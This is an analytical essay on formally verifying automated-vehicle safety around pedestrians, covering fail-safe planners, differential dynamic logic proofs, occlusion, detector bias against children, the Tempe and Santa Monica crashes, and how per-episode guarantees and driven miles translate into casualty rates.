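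*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses the same principle in a planner with several behaviours. Every behaviour must produce a planned trajectory and a fail-safe trajectory, and a verifier compares the fail-safe trajectory with the worst-case positions of other road users.

### Tests on a car and in traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving tests with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious program that set random speeds and steered from side to side. The program accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam vehicle, and the verification software stopped the car in front of it. In another, the car approached a foam pedestrian at the roadside while the software received simulated movements of someone entering the lane at 1.5 m/s. The car swerved into the next lane at 12.2 m/s, passed the foam pedestrian and stopped.

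The car remained safe in all the tests, which is good evidence that a real vehicle can carry out the manoeuvres and that the verification works with an untrustworthy planner. The tests do not show that the pedestrian model is correct, because the simulated pedestrian stayed below the assumed speed limit of 2 m/s and never did anything unexpected.

Pek and Althoff also recorded four drives on a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic, with a human at the wheel. They later calculated how often the software would have intervened. In the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations and failed to verify the other 101, or 1.64 per cent. They examined these cases by hand:

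| Reason for the intervention | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| Large uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Solver failed to find a manoeuvre | 14 | no |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | no |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff conclude that their method does not make the car overly conservative. But 101 checks failed in about 23 minutes of driving, an average of one every 14 seconds, although many probably belonged to the same few events. The driver had the right of way on most of the route and only three cases involved a pedestrian, so a shopping street with people along both kerbs would be a much harder test.

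The low intervention rate also depends on the assumed accelerations. The driving test settings allowed pedestrians to step onto the road, but still limited their acceleration to 0.6 m/s². If the settings had allowed everyone at the kerb to reach 2 m/s instantly, the software would have intervened whenever the driver passed someone closely at ordinary speed.

### A proof in differential dynamic logic

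Theorem proving can cover a whole class of cars and controllers with one proof. Differential dynamic logic describes systems that combine decisions, such as when to brake, with continuous motion. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, write their safety theorems in the form

init → [M] guarantee

This means that if the condition "init" holds at the start, every possible run of the program M ends in a state where "guarantee" holds. M contains both the controller and the equations of motion, in which position changes at the rate v and speed changes at the rate a. The software KeYmaera X checks the proof.

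The controller has two parts. A nominal controller, which may be a neural network, outputs an acceleration. A safety controller either applies that acceleration or replaces it with harder braking. In the proof, the nominal controller's output can be any value within fixed limits, so the theorem holds however that controller works, and engineers can replace the network without repeating the proof.

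The guarantee is that the car never exceeds a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. For a pedestrian on a crossing, the critical speed would be zero and the critical position would be the edge of the crossing. Suppose the controller decides every T seconds, the car can accelerate at up to A in the meantime, and it can brake at b. To accept any request, the safety controller then needs a remaining distance of at least

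vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b)

With T = 0.3 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 8 m/s², this distance is 7.6 m at 30 km/h, while the ordinary stopping distance is 6.8 m. The extra distance allows for a request to accelerate just before the car has to brake. Selvaraj and colleagues verified five versions of the controller and found that subtle changes in its decision logic created new dangerous cases that testing could easily have missed.

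The system they studied drives within a lane, and they did not model pedestrians. Another component supplies the critical position, and the theorem takes it as given. If that component assumes a pedestrian will stay on the pavement when she is about to cross, the critical position will be wrong, and a correctly working safety controller will still obey it.

### Passive and passive friendly safety

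Stefan Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal and André Platzer used differential dynamic logic to prove passive safety for ground robots among moving obstacles. In logical form, the property is

v = 0 or ‖p − o‖ > 0

at all times, where p is the robot's position and o is the obstacle's. The basic assumptions are a maximum obstacle speed V, a known braking ability b and a maximum reaction time ε.

For a car that does not accelerate, it is enough to begin braking while

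‖p − o‖ > vε + v²/(2b) + V(ε + v/b)

The first two terms are the car's stopping distance, and the last is how far the obstacle can move before the car stops. In the example with V = 2 m/s, the car at 30 km/h must begin braking at least 9.5 m from the pedestrian. The same condition limits the car to 5 km/h if it passes 1.5 m from her. The earlier calculation allowed 13 km/h because it accounted for the car driving past her, whereas this condition allows for the car driving straight at her. Part of the conservatism therefore comes from simplifying the geometry rather than from assumptions about how pedestrians might move.

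Passive safety permits a car to stop directly in front of someone who cannot avoid running into it. Passive friendly safety also requires the car to leave the other party enough room to stop. If that person needs a reaction time τ and can slow down at b′, the extra distance is

Vτ + V²/(2b′)

For example, a pedestrian with V = 2 m/s, τ = 0.5 s and b′ = 2 m/s² needs another 2 m. A child running at 3 m/s, with the same τ and b′, needs 3.75 m. The stronger property matters more for a child who runs into a stationary car, or a cyclist who can't brake in time, than for someone who walks into one. It also assumes that the other person notices the car and tries to stop.

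### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules proposed by the company Mobileye, defines when a car has behaved properly. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead:

d = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's reaction time. A is its highest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it must then achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front vehicle. If the distance falls below d, the rear vehicle has to respond by braking. For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero, and the formula gives the same 7.6 m as the safety controller above.

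Pedestrians do not keep to lanes, so this formula does not determine how fast a car may pass someone at the kerb. The safe speed depends on which movements count as reasonable. The car in the example may pass at 30 km/h if a reasonable pedestrian would wait, but at no more than 20 km/h if a reasonable pedestrian might set off at 1.5 m/s. Under RSS, responsibility is separate from harm, so a car that kept to the rules is not responsible for a collision with someone who behaved unreasonably.

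The IEEE 2846 standard addresses these choices by listing the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as their maximum speeds and accelerations, but it leaves the values open. Two companies can therefore both follow the standard while their cars pass the same pedestrian at quite different speeds.

Pek and Althoff object that RSS can't give strong guarantees because people may ignore its common-sense rules. They also object that it lacks a formal specification against which a car could verify its trajectories. The first objection applies to their own method too. Their software removes an assumption after someone breaks it, but until then its guarantee covers only legal behaviour.

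### Conservatism

A pedestrian's reachable set grows quickly. At a speed of up to 2 m/s, it is a disc of about 13 m² after one second and 314 m² after five. With a few people on each pavement, the discs soon cover the whole road, and a planner that had to avoid them for five seconds could only stop the car.

Fail-safe planning reduces this problem, because the worst-case prediction only has to extend until the car would have stopped. In the example, that is 1.34 s at 30 km/h and 0.75 s at 13 km/h. The rest of the plan can rely on ordinary forecasts.

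Gentler braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the prediction must cover more time. The predicted areas then grow larger, and the car has to drive more cautiously. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses fail-safe braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise. In the example, braking at 4 instead of 8 m/s² would lower the passing speed from 13 to 6.5 km/h. Planning for hard braking that the car will rarely use seems better than planning for gentle braking that slows it at every kerb.

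Some systems are less conservative because they do not check safety against the worst case for pedestrian behaviour. In *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested a reachability monitor on a small electric vehicle. Their software covers three pedestrian intentions, crossing the vehicle's path or walking along it in either direction, and uses the trajectory for the most likely one. If the estimated probability that a pedestrian will walk along the road is 60 per cent, the safety check ignores the 40 per cent chance of something else. Even if the vehicle's reachable set is calculated rigorously, the result does not guarantee the pedestrian's safety in the worst case.

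### When the model is wrong

Iberraken and Adouane point out that formal verification needs a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. Zhao and colleagues rate formal methods above road tests and simulation for covering scenarios, but below both for the realism of their models, because detailed models quickly become too large to verify. They also consider road tests to be, in a sense, the only real validation.

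Errors in the model of the car can matter as much as errors in the model of the pedestrian. If a wet road reduces braking from 8 to 5 m/s², the worst-case passing speed falls from 13 to 8 km/h. A car still travelling at 13 km/h would need 1.02 s to stop, but the pedestrian could enter its path after 0.75 s.

Engineers could set the limit on pedestrian acceleration by recording thousands of people setting off from the kerb and using the highest value they find. But such a limit holds only statistically, because after 999 exchangeable recordings, the next pedestrian can still exceed the maximum with a probability of up to 1 in 1,000. A guarantee of "always" based on this limit therefore has a failure probability that is not included in the theorem. A limit from physiology, such as the fastest human sprint, avoids this uncertainty but forces the car to pass every pedestrian very slowly.

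Another reply is that the car can monitor the assumptions while driving, as the set-based predictions do with speed limits and traffic rules. Monitoring works best for conditions that change slowly. If the car detects a wet road a minute before it meets a pedestrian, it can verify its manoeuvres assuming weaker braking, which only slows the trip. But a pedestrian may break an assumption less than a second before a collision, and the monitor then detects the violation too late for the car to respond.

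### Neural components

Iberraken and Adouane also report that few researchers had worked on verifying deep neural networks by 2023. The work they describe checks whether small changes to an input can alter a network's classification, which is far from proving that a network drives safely.

Fail-safe planning largely avoids the need to verify a neural planner. The verification software checks the planned trajectory itself, so the check works regardless of how the trajectory was produced, as the tests with the malicious program showed. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the car's driving decisions, and a separate layer checks them against set-based predictions and calculates fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel. The language model can make the car slow or indecisive, but under the assumptions of the proof it can't cause a collision.

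The same arrangement does not protect the car from errors in perception, because the verification software relies on the detected positions of people. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. Du and colleagues used a neural network to detect pedestrians in an indoor hall and observed position errors of up to 0.5 m. If the pedestrian in the example might be 0.5 m closer to the path than she appears, she could enter it after 0.5 s, and the highest passing speed falls from 13 to 6 km/h. The proof can allow for an error of known size in this way. If the network misses her, the software calculates no reachable set for her unless it also allows for undetected people. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) does this for places hidden from the sensors.

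## Pedestrians the car does not see or misclassifies

Conformal and worst-case proofs both start from a list of pedestrians with known positions. If the software misses someone, it computes no prediction region or reachable set for her, so the planner can route the car through the spot where she is standing without violating a constraint.

Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 2 per cent of crossings. A conformal planner with δ = 0.05 can then fail in those crossings and in 5 per cent of the rest, or about 7 per cent in total. A worst-case planner can still fail in the 2 per cent, although it guarantees safety in every crossing. A safety claim about the whole car therefore needs a model of what the sensors and the detection software can miss.

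### Behind a parked car

Occlusion, when an object blocks the sensors' view, is the easier case because the software can identify which parts of the street are hidden. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer place a virtual obstacle at every edge of the visible area that could hide someone who might reach the car's lane. They allow for every position along that edge and a range of speeds and directions, since these are unknown. The software calculates a reachable set for the obstacle, as it would for a visible road user, and rejects any plan whose fail-safe manoeuvre enters that set.

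They tested the method in simulation on vehicles hidden at junctions. In one scenario, a container blocks the car's view of a major road until the car is about 2 m from merging. A planner that considers only visible vehicles doesn't slow down for the first 2.1 s, then brakes too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacts. With the virtual obstacle, the car slows early and stops in time. If the road had been empty, the car could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

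The same idea works for a pedestrian behind a parked car. In the worst case, she becomes visible only when she reaches the side of the parked car that faces the road. If that side is w metres from the example car's path and she moves at V metres per second, she enters the path after w/V seconds. With a 0.3 s delay and braking of 8 m/s², the car is at rest by then only if its speed is at most

v = 8 × (w/V − 0.3)

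| Gap between parked car and path | Highest speed if she walks at 2 m/s | Highest speed if she runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | may not pass | may not pass |
| 1.0 m | 6 km/h | 1 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 13 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 2.0 m | 20 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 3.0 m | 35 km/h | 20 km/h |

Assuming that pedestrians accelerate gradually raised the limit on the car's speed to 27 km/h or more for someone standing in view at the kerb. The same assumption may not let the car go faster when a pedestrian is hidden, because she may already be at full speed when she appears.

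On a street lined with parked cars, the limit applies along the whole row, whether or not anyone is there. If the road is wide enough, steering one metre further from the parked cars raises the limit from 6 to 20 km/h for a walking pedestrian. Orzechowski and colleagues also suggest using what the sensors saw earlier. If a gap between two parked cars was empty half a second ago, a person moving at 2 m/s can have moved at most 1 m into it.

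The virtual-obstacle method ignores hidden lanes whose traffic must give way to the car, and movements for which the car would not be to blame. A similar rule for pedestrians could exclude anyone who steps out between parked cars, and the car could then pass at 30 km/h. The simulations also assume perfect perception, so virtual obstacles don't protect a person in plain view whom the detector misses.

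### Calibrating the perception software

Engineers can include sensing errors in a conformal guarantee by calibrating the detector and the predictor together. They make each forecast from the positions the car's software detected and compare it with the pedestrian's true position, measured independently. If the software misses a pedestrian, there is no forecast to compare, so the error is treated as infinite.

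If the software misses someone in 20 of the 999 recordings, those 20 infinite errors take up 20 of the 49 places above the 950th error. The radius then has to cover 97 per cent of the other crossings to reach 95 per cent overall. With 50 or more missed pedestrians, the radius is infinite. Even when the radius is finite, the guarantee does not protect the people the software misses, who count towards the permitted 5 per cent. If the engineers take the "true" positions from the car's own detections, they never learn about these people.

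Other researchers calibrate perception separately, using the error in what the software perceives now instead of the error in a forecast. Yang, Pappas, Mangharam and Lindemann (2023) use conformal prediction for control under sensor uncertainty, and *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) seeks statistical safety assurances for robots that navigate with learned perception. Calibration is meant to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true position lies within a certain distance of the estimated one. A controller can then add that distance to its safety margin.

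Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues describe a method that uses an ε-net, a finite set of states chosen so that every possible state is within a distance ε of one of them. Extending results from these states to the others requires assuming that the sensor readings and position estimates vary continuously with the state. For instance, if moving a pedestrian by 1 cm never changes the estimated position by more than 2 cm, a net with ε = 10 cm adds at most 30 cm to the error.

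Continuity is a reasonable assumption when measuring the distance to a wall but a poor one when detecting a person. As a pedestrian emerges from behind a van, a difference of a few centimetres can change a detector's output from nothing to "pedestrian", so there is no finite bound on how fast the estimate changes.

A second method in the survey treats the whole environment as a random draw and adjusts an existing perception system so that a given controller completes its task safely. For example, engineers could enlarge every detected box by a fixed amount. To choose that amount, they would record many streets, find the enlargement each street needs for the boxes to contain everyone, and apply the usual conformal rule to these numbers. A person the system does not detect remains a problem, because there is no box to enlarge.

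This guarantee requires the new street to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and each street counts as one observation, however many images the engineers take there. Night, rain or a different camera can change the errors even on the same street. A wider margin can change them too, because it changes the car's route and therefore the angles from which it sees people. Engineers can allow for this by scoring each street on the worst error over all positions the car might take. Calibrating on simulated images introduces another distribution shift, between simulated and real images. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues suggest robust conformal prediction for this shift, which again requires a limit on its size.

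### Children are harder to detect

An average detection rate can hide large differences between groups of pedestrians. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and compared their miss rates by gender, age and skin tone. Every detector missed a significantly higher proportion of children than adults. The miss rate for children was 20.14 per cent higher, which probably means percentage points, because the results list the difference between the two miss rates for each detector. A detector that missed 10 per cent of adults would then miss about 30 per cent of children, compared with 12 per cent if the figure were a relative increase.

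Size is a likely reason, since both children and undetected pedestrians tended to occupy smaller areas of the image. A 1.2 m tall child 20 m away looks as tall as a 1.8 m adult 30 m away. At 30 km/h, the example car needs 6.8 m to stop, so detecting someone at 20 m is early enough. At 72 km/h, it needs 31 m, and a detector that recognises adults at 30 m but children only at 20 m leaves the car 10 m less to brake for a child.

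A detector processes many images of the same person as the car approaches, so its miss rate per image differs from the share of people the car fails to detect. If a detector had a 30 per cent chance of missing a child in each image, independently of the other images, it would miss the child in ten consecutive images about six times in a million. But the misses aren't independent, because a child who is small, half hidden or in shadow in one image usually still is in the next.

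*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that leading algorithms performed clearly worse on children, so the problem had persisted for at least four years. These results are too old to give a miss rate for the detectors in today's robotaxis, and a car can combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

Calibrating by group can't fully correct the difference, because the software can't put an undetected child in the group "children". Engineers could instead calibrate by place, for example separately for streets near schools, which the car can identify from its map without detecting anyone.

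### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s), with an operator in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

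The car detected her 5.6 s before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
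| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions when making a new forecast. It also assigned goals by classification. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, but it gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The software therefore never forecast that the pedestrian would cross, even though she had been moving across the road for several seconds. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

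A correct forecast made as late as 2.6 s before the impact could have prevented the collision. The software first classified her as a bicycle at that point, when the car was about 50 m away. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, or 48 m with the example car's reaction delay.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 s before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

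The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

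A worst-case planner would have had her approximate position from the first detection. But its safety proof would have failed if the movements it allowed for had depended on her classification, because neither a stationary object nor a vehicle following its lane crosses the road sideways. To guard against misclassification, the planner would have to allow for every unidentified object moving like either a pedestrian or a vehicle. The car would then brake for many harmless objects, which Uber was trying to avoid.

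A conformal planner's exchangeability assumption could have held here. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Recordings of these people would have revealed large forecast errors. If someone walks at 1.4 m/s and the software forecasts that she will stay still, the forecast is wrong by 2.8 m after two seconds.

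Those errors could still have had no effect on the safety margin. At δ = 0.05, the radius can leave out every such crossing if they make up less than 5 per cent of the recordings. Engineers might also have calculated errors only for objects that kept the same track throughout the forecast. In that case, her crossing would have produced no two-second errors, because the system never kept one classification of her for longer than about 1.2 s.

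Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified her as a pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time.

### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign, then crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead, into the path of the Waymo car in the opposite lane. It was daylight and the road was dry.

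The company published its own account in Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, described the collision when it opened an investigation, in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The accounts compare as follows:

| | Waymo's account | Federal accounts |
|---|---|---|
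| Speed before braking | about 17 mph | 17 mph (NTSB) |
| Speed at contact | under 6 mph | not stated |
| Where the child came from | behind a tall SUV | between queuing vehicles (NTSB); behind a double-parked SUV (NHTSA) |
| Detection | as soon as she began to emerge | not stated |
| Attentive human driver | would have hit her at about 14 mph | no comparison |

The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

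The investigators have not published conclusions. The NTSB account, released on 3 March 2026, gives no probable cause and describes all aspects of the crash as still under investigation. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to examine whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact. A later Straits Times report, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the evaluation but gives no outcome. In the public copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA, the answer on how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits is blank.

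If Waymo's account is correct, its software neither missed nor misclassified the child once she was visible. The remaining question is how fast the car should have been going before she appeared. Waymo compared the car with an attentive driver in the same situation, which presumably includes the same speed, so the comparison doesn't answer that question. A driver who had slowed down because of the children and the queue might have stopped in time.

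Driving slightly slower could have let the Waymo car stop before contact. The example car, given its delay and brakes, travels 5.4 m while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, but only 4.8 m while stopping from 15 mph. The speed limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site, where it rose to 25 mph. This estimate relies on Waymo's figure for the contact speed and on an assumed braking performance, so it doesn't establish that the Waymo car would have stopped.

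A worst-case planner with virtual pedestrians would allow 17 mph (27 km/h) only if the gap between the queue and the car's path were at least 2.5 m for a child moving at 2 m/s, or 3.75 m for one running at 3 m/s. Vehicles in neighbouring lanes usually pass closer than that. The planner would have had to slow down, unless its model assumed that nobody runs out between queuing vehicles, an assumption the child would have broken.

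A conformal planner makes no forecast for a hidden pedestrian until she emerges. Its prediction regions for everyone already in view could all be correct, and the car could still hit her. Calibration on whole episodes could include such cases by counting every late appearance as a failed forecast, but recordings from ordinary streets would contain too few late appearances to represent a school at drop-off time.

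## From a bound per crossing to a casualty rate

Regulators and insurers count deaths and injuries per hour or per mile, while a conformal planner's δ is a probability of failure per episode. To compare a planner's guarantee with a road-safety target, engineers have to convert the units and estimate how many of the failures would hurt someone.

### From episodes to hours

Each episode in the CARLA experiment by Lindemann and colleagues lasts 30 seconds, so a car driving through these episodes back to back completes 120 an hour. At δ = 0.05, the guarantee permits an average of up to 120 × 0.05 = 6 failures an hour.

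This rate can be compared with a figure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A footnote in the 2022 text gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, which "could be considered for market introduction". The Commission derived it from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

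The EU criterion is stricter than the average for US roads. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, counting all road users. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, four times the criterion.

If every failure of the planner killed someone, meeting the EU figure through the conformal bound alone would require

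δ ≤ 10⁻⁷ / 120 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

A finite margin needs δ ≥ 1/(n + 1), so the engineers would have to record about 1.2 billion exchangeable episodes. That is ten million hours of driving, or nearly 14 months for 1,000 cars operating around the clock. If only whole drives are exchangeable, they would need 1.2 billion drives.

### From a breach to a death

The comparison is rough because the theorem defines failure as a breach of the required distance, and very few breaches kill anyone. A planner that actually failed six times an hour would still meet the EU figure if at most one in 60 million failures were fatal.

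In the earlier example, which used invented shares, a miss rate of 5 per cent led to a distance violation in 0.1 per cent of crossings, or 0.12 violations an hour. If one violation in 1,000 ends in contact and one contact in 100 is fatal, that gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths an hour, 12 times the EU figure. These shares matter as much as δ, but the theorem does not give any of them. The engineers would have to measure them, which is nearly as hard as measuring the death rate directly because contacts and deaths are so rare.

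Many 30-second stretches of driving also contain no pedestrian. If only one in ten has a pedestrian, the permitted failures drop to 0.6 an hour and the required number of recordings drops to 120 million, still far more than any calibration set described so far contains.

In other respects the comparison favours the planner. The EU figure covers everyone the vehicle might kill, including passengers and people in other cars, whatever the cause, whereas the conformal bound covers only pedestrians the software tracks, and only while the assumptions hold. A death like the one in Tempe would count towards the EU figure even if it resulted from a perception error that the theorem assumes will not happen.

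### What miles without a death can prove

Instead of proving anything about the planner, a company can drive and count. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of no death in N miles is then exp(−λN), which falls to 5 per cent when λN = ln 20, or about 3. After N miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound is therefore

λ ≤ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single death raises the 3 to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3.

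In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) brought this kind of calculation into the debate about self-driving cars. They found that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before a company releases its cars.

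It is even harder to show that a fleet kills fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. About 7,300 pedestrians died in US traffic in 2023, according to federal counts. With about 3.2 trillion vehicle miles a year, that is 2.3 deaths per billion miles. The table shows how far a fleet must drive without an event before the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate below the human rate. The last row uses Waymo's estimate for human drivers in the cities where it operates.

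| Event | Rate for human drivers | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any road user | 1.34 per 100 million miles | 224 million |
| Death of a pedestrian | 2.3 per billion miles | 1.3 billion |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 0.34 per million miles | 8.7 million |

These distances assume the fleet kills no pedestrians. A fleet that killed 20 per cent fewer pedestrians than human drivers would need to drive between 20 and 30 billion miles for a 50 per cent chance of showing the difference.

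The same arithmetic applies to the two-level conformal guarantee. At β = 0.05 and a very small δ, a finite radius needs about 3/δ recordings. For the EU figure, that is 3.6 billion episodes, or 30 million hours. The rule of three also requires 30 million hours without a death to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the theorem does not reduce the amount of data needed. Its advantage is that engineers can run a new predictor on old recordings, whereas a new software release starts with no miles driven. This advantage shrinks if the new release drives differently and pedestrians react to it.

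*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so the post argues that it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. It also cautions that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

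The conclusion drawn from a safety record can depend heavily on what the engineers believed beforehand. Suppose a car kills either 0.5 or 10 pedestrians per billion miles, and nobody knows which. If the engineers start at even odds, then after 271 million miles without a pedestrian death, the probability that the car has the higher rate is 7 per cent. If they start out 90 per cent sure that it has the lower rate, the probability after the same distance is 0.8 per cent.

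### Waymo's pedestrian record

Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Seven crashes in that distance injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, which makes the reduction 93 per cent. Both counts include crashes for which the pedestrian or another driver was to blame.

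The gap is far too large to be chance, even though seven is a small number. If the benchmark of 93 is exact, a 95 per cent Poisson interval for the reduction runs from 84 to 97 per cent. But the benchmark is uncertain, because Waymo starts from crashes that human drivers reported to the police and raises the number to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 63 crashes and the reduction 89 per cent, so the correction hardly affects the conclusion.

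A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025), from Waymo's own research programme, applied the same approach to 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the paper found 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. The reduction has therefore stayed about the same while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, examined the crashes independently in *Rise of the machines*. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes that met this test per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the study covered about 50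 million driverless miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent for injury crashes of all kinds. The IIHS figures are for all road users and don't separately confirm the result for pedestrians.

The IIHS method depends on descriptions that the companies write themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal crash reports. The companies had recorded an injury in a separate field for 241 crashes, but the model classified 18 of these as not worth reporting because the description didn't mention the injury. It did the same with 237 of the 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency, because the description didn't mention the police. A study that relied only on the descriptions would therefore miss some serious crashes and make the cars look safer than they are.

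Jang also found that injury comparisons in general can mislead, because driverless cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. In the sample, 28 per cent of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. This matters little for Waymo's pedestrian figure, because a pedestrian can be injured whether or not the car has passengers.

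The choice of benchmark is more debatable. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that "safer than humans" is better than nothing but not good enough. The average that Waymo beats includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it can't calculate a crash rate for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

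One study uses a better comparison group, recent cars with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that this study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for those cars, and 92 per cent fewer than for the overall driving population. So the age of the other cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. The study doesn't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

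Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, so the comparison could be biased in either direction, depending on when the cars drive most.

### Deaths, new cities and the next release

Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category, saying it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. At the US average rate, 271.3 million miles would result in 0.62 pedestrian deaths, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 54 per cent chance of killing no pedestrians. At an assumed average of 15 mph, driving that distance takes about 18 million hours, well short of the 30 million hours without a death needed for the EU figure.

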